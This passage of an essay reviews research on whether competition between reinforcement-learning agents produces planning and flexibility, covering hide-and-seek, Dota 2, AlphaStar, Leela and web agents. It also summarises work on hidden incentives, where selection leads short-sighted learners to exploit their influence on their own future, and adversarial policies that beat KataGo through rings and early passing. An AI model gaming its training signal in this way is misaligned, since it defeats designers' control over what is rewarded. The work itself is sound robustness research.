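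Another was a second network that estimated future rewards during training. It received information about the whole arena, including what the agents couldn't see. When the researchers limited it to what the agents could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps.

Variety in the arena also mattered. Agents reached four stages without walls, but only two when each side also had just one player. In that case, the hiders mostly ran away, carrying boxes as shields. All these agents had rivals and the same reward, so neither explains the difference between two stages and six.

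The variants also bear on Ngo's second claim, that interaction effects are hard to predict. In one, the seekers earned points by collecting food, and the hiders lost points whenever the seekers collected it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in.

In another world, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food that kept reappearing in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square, but when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Although the researchers had written every rule of these worlds, they had to run the training to find out what the agents would do.

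### Were the hiders planning?

Fort building looks like foresight, because hiders do the work long before they get any reward for it. Training rewarded preparation because the discount factor was 0.998, which corresponds to a horizon of about 500 steps, or more than two games. If a hider moves a box at step 20, its first reward comes at step 97 and still counts for 0.998⁷⁷ ≈ 86% of its full value.

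But a hider could collect that reward without representing the future. It might have learned to drag any nearby box to a wall during the preparation phase and lock it there. The strategies also appeared slowly, which suggests habit rather than planning. The seekers took about 380 million games, or some 91 billion steps, to discover surfing. An agent that understood boxes and ramps, and could simulate sequences of actions before trying them, should have needed far fewer. The learning algorithm seems to have done most of the searching, by trial and error across games.

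The two sides also showed flexibility over the whole of training, adapting to each other repeatedly through changes to the network's weights. But a seeker locked out during the fort-building stage did not work out what a ramp was for within that game. The final agents did cope with small changes to the game. When Baker and colleagues raised the number of hiders to between four and six, or added one or two ramps, the hiders' score fell only gradually.

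### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

If the agents had gained general abilities from hide-and-seek, they should learn new tasks faster. Baker and colleagues tested this with five single-agent tasks that used the same kinds of objects and actions as the game. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents previously rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely seen (count-based exploration).

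| Task | What the agent has to do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
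| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slower to learn |

After hundreds of millions of games, the hide-and-seek agents won on only three of the five tasks, all by small margins. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were entangled, meaning the network could not easily use one part of what it had learned without the rest. A hider might, for instance, be able to line up boxes only as part of a routine for escaping seekers. They conjecture that hide-and-seek helped on tasks where the agents could reuse ways of perceiving the world, but not on those that required reusing the skills themselves.

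They also ran the tests on agents saved at each of the six stages. On "lock and return", which requires the agent to remember where it started while it does something else, scores rose with every stage, and the last agents did 20% better than the first. This is probably the experiment's best evidence that competition improved an ability that planning would use. But in the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents that had mastered building forts and using ramps. Agents were best at counting objects in the first stage and got worse afterwards.

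The comparison with exploration agents is close to a fair test of competition, except that the exploration agents faced no hazards in place of rivals. Their behavior also depended on what the researchers chose to count. They moved boxes a lot when the count covered only box positions, but much less when it covered everything they could observe. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use boxes without anyone singling out boxes as important.

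Bansal and colleagues found a larger effect in a simpler test. They put a humanoid trained in sumo wrestling in a simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training, and compared it with a humanoid trained alone to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed upright for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. However, only the wrestler had trained against shoves, so its advantage may not come from having a rival. Testing this would require a third humanoid trained alone against random shoves. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about agency, because staying upright is a matter of balance.

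### Can people outwit the agents?

Playing against people is a different kind of test, because people change their strategy between games. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on capture the flag, a team game in the video game Quake III. Players take the flag from the other team's base and carry it to their own, and they can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Each game lasted five minutes, or 4,500 actions per player, on a new, randomly generated map. A matching rule favoured teammates and opponents of similar skill.

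Agents in ordinary self-play learned nothing from a reward for winning alone, because it came too rarely and too late. So each agent also had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The training periodically replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, which adjusted these internal rewards towards whatever helped teams win. Early in training, the agents valued picking up the flag highly, and later they gave more weight to tagging opponents and preventing captures. The short-term drives that Ngo attributes to human evolution may have arisen in a similar way.

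A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players on maps that neither side had seen. Some of this margin came from speed and aim. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for the humans, and their tagging accuracy was 80%, compared with 48%. But when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than the humans.

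Two professional games testers then looked for a weakness in the agents. After six hours of practice, they could win consistently on one fixed, complicated map. They worked out which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and talked during play so they could carry the flag along other routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. The testers could learn from one game to the next, but the agents couldn't because their networks were frozen. Still, a flexible player might have noticed within a game that its opponents kept avoiding it. The agents had learned to handle new maps very well, but apparently hadn't learned to handle opponents who were studying them.

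Some agents showed signs of longer-range behaviour. They learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, giving up other opportunities for a later reward. Only agents whose network had a fast part and a slow part did this, a structure Jaderberg and colleagues had designed to encourage memory and forward planning. Agents without it also trained against rivals, so the waiting seems to have required a suitable network as well as competition.

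They also probed the network for the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about the past, present and future of the game. The network did particularly well on questions about the past. When the question was whether both flags were lying loose in the field, the probe scored 91% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, compared with 70% for a self-play agent with a simpler design. Good memory would help an agent plan, but it isn't evidence that the agent does so.

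### Do more rivals produce more skill?

If competition drives the learning, more of it should produce better agents. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du et al., 2019) tested this in a world modelled on online role-playing games. Agents wander over a map of tiles and need food and water to survive. Water never runs out, but an eaten food tile has only a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step. Agents can also attack each other and steal supplies. An agent earns 1 point for each step it stays alive. Survival is trivial for an agent alone and gets hard only when others eat the same food.

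The researchers trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them. Crowded worlds are more dangerous, so to compare agents from two settings fairly, the researchers put them in the same world and measured which lived longer. The agents from the more crowded setting always did, even when the shared world was not especially crowded.

This is direct evidence that more competition can yield more skill. But the number of separate networks controlling the agents also rose with the number of agents, from one in the smallest setting to eight in the largest, so the advantage could come from the number of rivals, their variety, or both. Bansal and colleagues had already found that variety matters. Humanoid sumo wrestlers that trained only against the newest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those whose opponents came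 from the more recent half of the training history won 63%.

Suarez and colleagues also ran tests on a single fixed map, where larger groups of agents explored more of it and separate populations settled in different regions to avoid each other. On random maps, even small groups explored well. They conclude that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", because it can only intensify what the environment already offers. Hide-and-seek without walls fits this conclusion.

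The clearest evidence that more rivals produce more skill comes from Neural MMO, whose agents could hardly plan. Each agent's network was very small, reacted only to the 15 × 15 tiles around the agent, and had no memory of earlier steps. The training horizon was about a hundred steps, but a network like this has little room to represent future moves.

### How long can the arms race go on?

Baker and colleagues thought that hide-and-seek in its existing form would probably not go beyond six stages, because its world allows only so many strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that two-player zero-sum games have a more general limit. As the players improve, the strategies still worth using shrink to a small set that beat each other in a circle, so the agents stop meeting anything new. They wrote in 2024 that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning innovation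 that keeps building on earlier innovations. They expect progress to come from richer social situations, where agents have lasting relationships and reasons to cooperate.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) draws on the principle behind Haldane's calculation about drowning relatives and argues that an autocurriculum could in theory produce endless innovations, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and how much the agents can learn. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) introduces a benchmark for open-ended learning among many agents at very large scale. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses language models that can process images to inspect what the agents have learned.

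The 2026 paper describes open-ended learning as training with no final objective fixed in advance, after which an agent must adapt promptly to any situation its world can produce. This tests flexibility much better than hide-and-seek did. The seekers took about 100 million games to learn to use ramps, whereas an agent that adapted promptly would use a ramp in the first game where it encountered one.

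## Does competition lengthen the planning horizon?

Ngo expects rivals to push an agent towards longer-term plans. But the designer sets the training horizon, and so decides how much the future counts, before the agent meets any rival. Measuring the effect of competition therefore requires separating it from the effect of the designer's choice.

### The half-life of a reward

With a discount factor γ, a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. Its half-life is the delay at which this falls to one half:

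γⁿ = ½, so n = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − γ)

The approximation works because −ln γ is almost equal to 1 − γ when γ is close to 1. For γ = 0.99, the exact half-life is 69.0 steps, and the approximation gives 69.3.

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play, in matches that lasted about 20,000 steps. Each team of five heroes defends a base, and a match ends when one team destroys the main building in the other's base. A match takes about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so each step lasted 0.133 seconds.

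OpenAI (2018) raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run that year. The formula gives a half-life of 346 steps (46 seconds) for the lower value and 2,310 steps (about five minutes) for the higher one, matching OpenAI's published figures. Both were long for the time. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used, was half a second.

The version that beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019 came from a new run that lasted ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its horizon as the step length divided by 1 − γ, which is about 1.44 times the half-life. They raised this horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over the run. Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, whose horizon went from 180 to 360 seconds. Converted to half-lives, the settings were roughly:

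| Training run | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 run, at first | 0.998 | 46 seconds | Practically 0 |
| 2018 run, later | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| Champion version, at first | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | Practically 0 |
| Champion version, at the end | 0.99984 | 10 minutes | 4% |
| Rerun, at the end | 0.99963 | 4 minutes | 0.06% |

Even with the longest horizon, winning had little direct influence on what the agent learned to do in the opening minutes. It could learn the early game because OpenAI also rewarded it for progress along the way, such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues say these extra rewards were important for successful training. In the simpler one-against-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and ended up weaker.

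### What a longer horizon did for OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues also tested the horizon directly by taking a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training several times, each time with a different horizon. They started with a skilled agent because they didn't expect long-range planning in one that was still learning the basics. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tested (6–12 minutes), but the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although Rerun's horizon never exceeded 360 seconds. From this, Berner and colleagues infer that increasing OpenAI Five's horizon from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important.

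This supports part of Ngo's argument. In Dota 2, an agent trained to value the more distant future has an advantage over rivals trained to value only the near future. But only the researchers could lengthen the horizon. The agent that continued with a 180-second horizon also played against copies of itself the whole time, and this didn't change the weight of a reward ten minutes away.

The experiment measured wins, so it doesn't show whether the agents with longer horizons looked further ahead or just acquired better habits. In a separate analysis, Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent planned to attack a tower or was dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They trained small extra networks to predict later events from the agent's memory, including whether a hero would soon help to destroy a given building. In the first game against OG, this prediction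 rose for two heroes as they attacked a tower, and dropped to zero when enemy heroes chased them away.

Training this predictor did not change the agent, so the agent's memory must already have contained useful information about what would happen in the next minute or two. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because an experienced spectator could have made similar predictions from the heroes' positions without planning to attack the tower.

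### Does a rival reward long plans or short ones?

By Ngo's argument, competition should favour long plans, because an agent gains an advantage by looking further ahead than its rivals. The results for longer horizons in Dota 2 are consistent with this.

However, a rival makes the future harder to control. Suppose the rival disrupts each step of a plan independently with probability p. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 0.2, a ten-step plan succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, whereas an agent with no rival or other disturbances could carry out the same plan every time.

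How long a plan is worth making depends on what it pays. Suppose an n-step plan pays n points if the agent completes it and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is n(1 − p)ⁿ:

| Steps in the plan | Payoff if p = 0.05 | Payoff if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3.87 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 7.17 | 0.23 |

The best plan length is roughly 1/p, or about 20 steps against the milder rival and 4 or 5 against the more disruptive one. Other things equal, then, a more disruptive rival should make an agent plan less far ahead.

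A disruptive rival has the same effect as a lower discount factor. If a reward is discounted by a factor of γ at each step and the agent also has a probability p of losing it at each step, its expected value is multiplied by γ(1 − p) per step. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.2, this factor is 0.792, and the half-life of the reward's value falls from 69 steps to 3. Raising γ to 0.9997, as OpenAI did, would barely lengthen that half-life, because nearly all of the loss comes from the rival.

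The calculation assumes that the agent sticks to one fixed plan and that disruptions are random. Real rivals are partly predictable, and a good plan includes replies to their likely moves. If the agent can foresee half of the disruptions and prepare for them, p falls to 0.1 and the ten-step plan survives 35% of the time. Competition therefore gives an agent a reason to model its rivals, and long plans are worth making only if it can do this well.

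Games differ in how far ahead a player can usefully plan. In chess, a check leaves the opponent with few legal replies, so a player can work out a long series of checks with some confidence. In Dota 2, ten heroes act at once and neither team sees the whole map. Berner and colleagues noticed that OpenAI Five used its resources and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Using them early would make sense if opponents often prevent that opportunity, but an agent that discounts the future too heavily would behave the same way.

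### Lookahead in a chess network

The chess network Leela provides the most detailed evidence of lookahead in a network trained on a competitive game. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that could predict the network's best move two turns ahead. They count each player's turn as one move, so two turns ahead is Leela's next move after the opponent's reply. By the same count, the seventh move in the puzzles Cruz studied is Leela's fourth.

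Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by replacing its activity on a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity on the square where Leela's move after the present one would land lowered the log-odds of the correct present move by 1.88 on average in one of the middle layers, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The same change to the most sensitive unrelated square lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

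They also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the present one. When they set one number in that part to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the network sometimes chooses its present move because of a future one.

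Cruz also found evidence that Leela considers more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose another. Information about the seventh move was faint, so that move is probably close to the limit of its lookahead.

The results also fit the idea that long plans are useful when the opponent's replies are predictable. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the first two moves landed on the same square, often because Leela sacrificed a piece and the opponent captured it. The evidence of lookahead was weaker in the remaining puzzles. But the researchers chose hard positions with a single winning move, so the network may look ahead less in an ordinary game.

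It is tempting to credit competition with this lookahead, but Leela's training also involved an explicit planner. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes, the training games come from self-play in which a program called Monte Carlo tree search chooses the moves. At each turn:

1. The network suggests promising moves, and the search program follows them into possible future positions.
2. The network estimates who is winning in the positions that the search reaches.
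3. The program examines promising lines more often, and plays the move it has examined most.
4. The network learns to predict how often the search examined each move, and who went on to win the game.

Leela's developers wrote a search program and trained the network to reproduce its conclusions in a single forward pass. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from games played by an earlier model rather than its own. Leela may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating search, so its training doesn't show whether competing against a rival would have been enough.

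Lookahead also doesn't always decide what Leela plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network preferred the right move but the final output was a different one. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the one Leela chose. The final layers were biased towards safe moves and against sacrifices. When the researchers counteracted this bias, the network found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Caution presumably helps in most games, but here it overrode a correct plan. An agent can therefore get better at planning, in Ngo's sense, without always choosing actions by their outcomes.

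### Planning without an opponent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless early push can make the puzzle unsolvable. No opponent interferes, so p = 0 in the calculation above, and Sokoban should reward planning if any game without competition does.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies DRC, a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error. "Model-free" means that the learning algorithm had no model of the game with which to try out moves in advance. The researchers used probes to find plans in the network's activity and track how those plans formed. When they altered the plans, the network's actions changed accordingly. The planning resembled a search that works forwards from the present position and backwards from the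 goal at the same time. It appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computing time, as one would expect if the network used that time to plan.

An agent can therefore learn to plan without a rival and without a search program to imitate. This agrees with Ngo's claim that complex environments select for agency, and it makes Leela's lookahead weaker evidence for the effect of competition in particular. A rival might still have led to deeper planning. Comparing the two networks' lookahead cannot settle this, because chess and Sokoban differ too much, and so does the networks' training.

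### Selection beyond the training horizon

The training horizon limits what the learning algorithm rewards, but designers sometimes add a process that selects agents based on their results over a longer period. In population training, for example, they may replace weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. This can reward delayed effects that the discount factor was supposed to exclude.

Suppose that at every step an agent either takes 1 point or invests, which yields 3 points at the next step. With γ = 0, the learning algorithm gives no weight to future rewards. It counts 1 point for taking and 0 for investing, so it reinforces taking. Suppose also that the designer compares the agents' total scores every 100 steps and copies the agent with the highest score. An agent that always takes has 100 points, and one that always invests has 99 × 3 = 297, so the designer copies the investor even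 though the learning algorithm reinforces taking.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, whose title refers to a system's incentive to change the situations it will face later. They found that adding an outer layer of learning or selection could lead a short-sighted learner to exploit its influence on its own future. Their remedy was to rotate learners through different environments. In the example above, an agent that invests would then leave the 3 points to whichever agent came next, so selection would no longer favour investing.

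The strength of the effect depends on the balance between selection and learning. In the 100 steps between comparisons, the learning algorithm keeps moving the investors back towards taking. If it works quickly, they may all have switched to taking before the designer can copy them.

The capture-the-flag agents from the previous section trained in a population of this kind, so the results of whole games affected which networks were kept. However, competing for a place in the population is different from having an opponent. A designer could apply the same selection to agents that solve Sokoban puzzles alone, by ranking them and copying the best.

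Selection could also lengthen the training horizon itself, if the designer let it adjust the discount factor γ. In Dota 2, agents with longer horizons won more often, so selection by wins would probably have raised γ until further increases stopped helping. This is a plausible way for competition to affect how much an agent values the future, but I don't think it shows that competition alone lengthens the horizon, because the designer has to allow it.

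### Longer horizons for language agents

Language models can also act as agents, for example by using a web browser. Their training horizon is often a limit on the number of actions in one attempt. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) varied this limit without competing agents. They trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, to carry out tasks on websites. After each round of practice, they trained the model to imitate its successful attempts.

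The experiment began with limits of 5, 10 and 20 actions per attempt. The agent with a limit of 5 learned quickly, then got worse with more training. In tests, where it could take many more actions, it often stopped too early because every attempt it had imitated had ended within five. The agent with a limit of 20 learned more slowly. At first it learned to associate going back or clicking on random links with success, because successful attempts often included some useless actions. After several rounds it began to recover. Longer limits helped on complicated websites that required exploration, and made little difference on simpler ones.

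In a larger experiment, Shen and colleagues compared fixed limits with one that rose during training. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed on two sets of web tasks:

| Limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 actions | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 actions | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| 10, rising to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Current agents score much higher, but the comparison is still useful. On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 made the model perform worse than it did without training, while gradually raising the limit gave the best result on both sets. OpenAI also raised the horizon gradually when it trained OpenAI Five. A long horizon seems to help more once an agent has learned the basics, so longer may not always be better.

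The agents with the rising limit also behaved differently. In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with enough good reviews. Early in training, it stuck with the first recipe it found. Later, it tried one recipe, met a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another that gave no temperature, and went back to the list to find a third. The agent had become more flexible within a single attempt without training against an opponent. But this isn't evidence of greater lookahead, and the agent wrote less reasoning before each action as it learned to take more of them.

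*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin et al., 2026) examines what a model needs to plan over many steps. The researchers built artificial worlds in which an agent combines ingredients in the right order to make something, so they could control task length and the quality of the training examples. Models that had learned only the individual skills struggled to combine them into long plans, but a few long examples helped substantially. Models also did better on long tasks when trained to work out how each action would change the world than when trained to predict actions directly. Examples with poor decisions did severe damage because the errors accumulated over many steps.

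If the same holds for agents that learn against each other, rivals could make long plans harder to learn as well as less rewarding. With p = 0.2, only about one attempt in nine at a ten-step plan would succeed, so the agent would have few successes to learn from. It might then learn to plan better if its opponents early in training were weaker or more predictable. Men and colleagues didn't include rivals, so this is only a conjecture.

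It is also risky to judge a language model's planning from what it writes, because a written plan may have little to do with how the model picks a move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning that chooses moves in noughts and crosses. In one, the model described the board wrongly, but in the same passage it worked out that its move would force the opponent to block, and it chose an optimal move. In another, it wrote that there was one empty square when there were six, and again chose an optimal move. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through future positions.

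### How to isolate the effect of competition

A direct test would vary the competition while keeping the training horizon fixed. Sokoban would be a good place to start, because researchers already know how to find plans in a network that plays it. One could add a second player that moves boxes out of the way, and train four groups of agents:

| Group | What interferes with the agent's plans |
|---|---|
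| Learning rival | A second player that learns alongside the agent and gains when the agent fails |
| Recorded rival | Saved versions of a second player from another agent's training, in the order in which they arose |
| Random disturbance | Boxes that move as often as the rival would move them, but at random |
| No disturbance | Nothing |

All four groups would use the same network, discount factor, puzzles and amount of practice, and none would use a search program. After training, every agent would solve the same new puzzles alone. Researchers would use probes to measure how many future moves each agent's network represents, then alter those representations to check whether they affect the agent's actions. In a separate test, each agent would choose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away.

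Comparing the groups would separate the possible explanations. If the agents with a learning rival looked further ahead than those with random disturbance, a purposeful opponent would have lengthened planning more than difficulty alone did. If the agents with a recorded rival looked just as far ahead as those with a learning rival, a series of improving opponents would be enough to produce the effect, even if those opponents didn't respond to this particular agent. If the undisturbed agents looked furthest ahead, the broken-plan argument would hold, at least in this game.

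The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several values of γ, since a rival might encourage planning only when the training horizon is long enough to include the plans' rewards. They should also vary how often the rival can interfere. I expect agents to learn longer plans against a rival that moves a box occasionally, in ways they can learn to predict, than against one that moves boxes constantly.

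Each existing experiment covers part of this design. Berner and colleagues varied the horizon with opponents always present, and Shen and colleagues varied it with none. Neural MMO comes closer because the number of competitors varied while the training horizon stayed the same, but its agents' networks were too simple to show an effect on planning.

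## Do agents trained against others adapt to new opponents and partners?

Ngo expects rivals to make an agent more flexible, because it has to change its plans when they interfere. Two different abilities can look like flexibility. An agent may already know a good reply to most of what it meets, like a chess player who has memorised replies to forty openings. Or it may adjust during an episode to a co-player it has never met, by inferring from that player's behaviour what to do next. Researchers call this in-context adaptation if the network's weights stay fixed while the agent adjusts. A chess player adapts during a game when they notice that their opponent plays badly without queens and start offering to exchange them.

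### Going in circles

An agent that trains only against its newest copy can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so a graph of those wins would look like constant progress, even though version 301 plays exactly like version 1.

DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the same problem in StarCraft II, where one type of unit beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

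One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version trains against all the earlier ones. Suppose the earlier versions played rock once and paper twice. Against this mixture, rock scores (0 − 1 − 1)/3 = −⅔ on average, while paper and scissors each score ⅓. The next version therefore plays paper or scissors, and joins the mixture. Over time the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach a third each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. This works in any two-player zero-sum game, at least in theory. But the guarantee covers only the mixture of versions, so the newest version may still play scissors every time and lose to an opponent who notices.

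### AlphaStar's league

Fictitious self-play also wastes many games on old opponents that the agent nearly always beats. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) had AlphaStar play harder opponents more often. An agent that beats an opponent with probability x meets that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where the designer chooses p. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 70% and 40% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, so the agent plays about 2% of its games against the easiest opponent and 78% against the hardest.

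Even this was not enough, because an agent's past versions may all share a weakness that none of them exploits. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of twelve agents with different jobs:

| Type of agent | Number | Main opponents | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and past players from the whole league | Beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
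| League exploiter | 6 | Past players from the whole league | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player practise by attacking the weak points in their game, and who doesn't need to be able to beat anyone else. Main agents also spent up to 15% of their games on past exploiters and on old opponents they could no longer beat. Frozen copies of the agents regularly joined the league as new players, and after 44 days it had almost 900 players.

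In a smaller experiment with one map and one of the game's three races, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. They also found that an agent can have a high rating despite forgetting how to beat its past versions. An agent trained by pure self-play was rated almost as highly as one that also met past opponents, but it won an average of 46% of games against whichever past version it did worst against, compared with about 70% for agents that trained against past versions.

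AlphaStar learned its strategies from human games as well as from competition. Its networks first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which put them above 84% of ranked players. During league training against other agents, a penalty for straying too far from human play kept old strategies in use. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them, and Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly. The network had a memory of the current game, so it could respond to what it saw an opponent build, but its ranking doesn't show how much this contributed to its success.

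### Spinning tops

Some programs became superhuman by self-play without any league. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation, in which a game's strategies form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where players of similar skill have many different styles, and narrow again towards perfect play.

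The simplest version of the theory divides strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so strategies can beat each other in a cycle only within a layer. For example, adding dynamite to rock-paper-scissors, where it beats the other three options, creates a second, higher layer. A learner that remembers only its latest opponent may cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever if it keeps finding the ordinary counter before it finds dynamite. If it has to beat all three at once, only dynamite works. More generally, a learner is guaranteed to keep improving if it trains against a population with at least as many strategies as the largest layer it still has to get through. Layers near the top are small, so a small population, or even self-play, may be enough there.

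In practice, nobody can collect every strategy in the wide part. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this using Go. Two players could each use their early moves to encode a number, look up in a table which number wins, and have the loser resign. The table can make any strategy beat any other. Go leaves room to encode at least 1,000 bits this way, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next. People wouldn't play these strategies, but a learning algorithm might waste time on similar ones. Starting from human games, as AlphaStar did, avoids much of this because the agent begins at a higher skill level.

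To test the theory, the researchers took nine real games and sampled about 1,000 strategies for most of them, using search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. The samples had the predicted shape. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes, always choosing the weakest new strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every game. The theory fails for some games invented by theorists. In Blotto, where players divide their troops among several battlefields, stronger players need to mix more strategies, so the shape keeps widening as skill increases.

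Records of human play partly support this. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed over 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found the most circularity, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, among players with middling ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that the population size needed for training did not always match the size of the largest circular group of strategies.

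### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that amateurs can beat but that beats KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play. If circles become rare as skill rises, a superhuman program should not lose to such a weak player. They froze KataGo while training the adversary, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

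Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. They then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

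This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

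KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. That stopped the original adversary, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others. One was an arms race in which KataGo and an adversary took turns to improve for nine rounds. The other was a Go program with a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, in case the old type was to blame. They trained new adversaries against each:

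| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 steps. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 steps. But several attacks needed little computing power. The two-stone attack took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, and the attack that won 81% of games took less than 5%.

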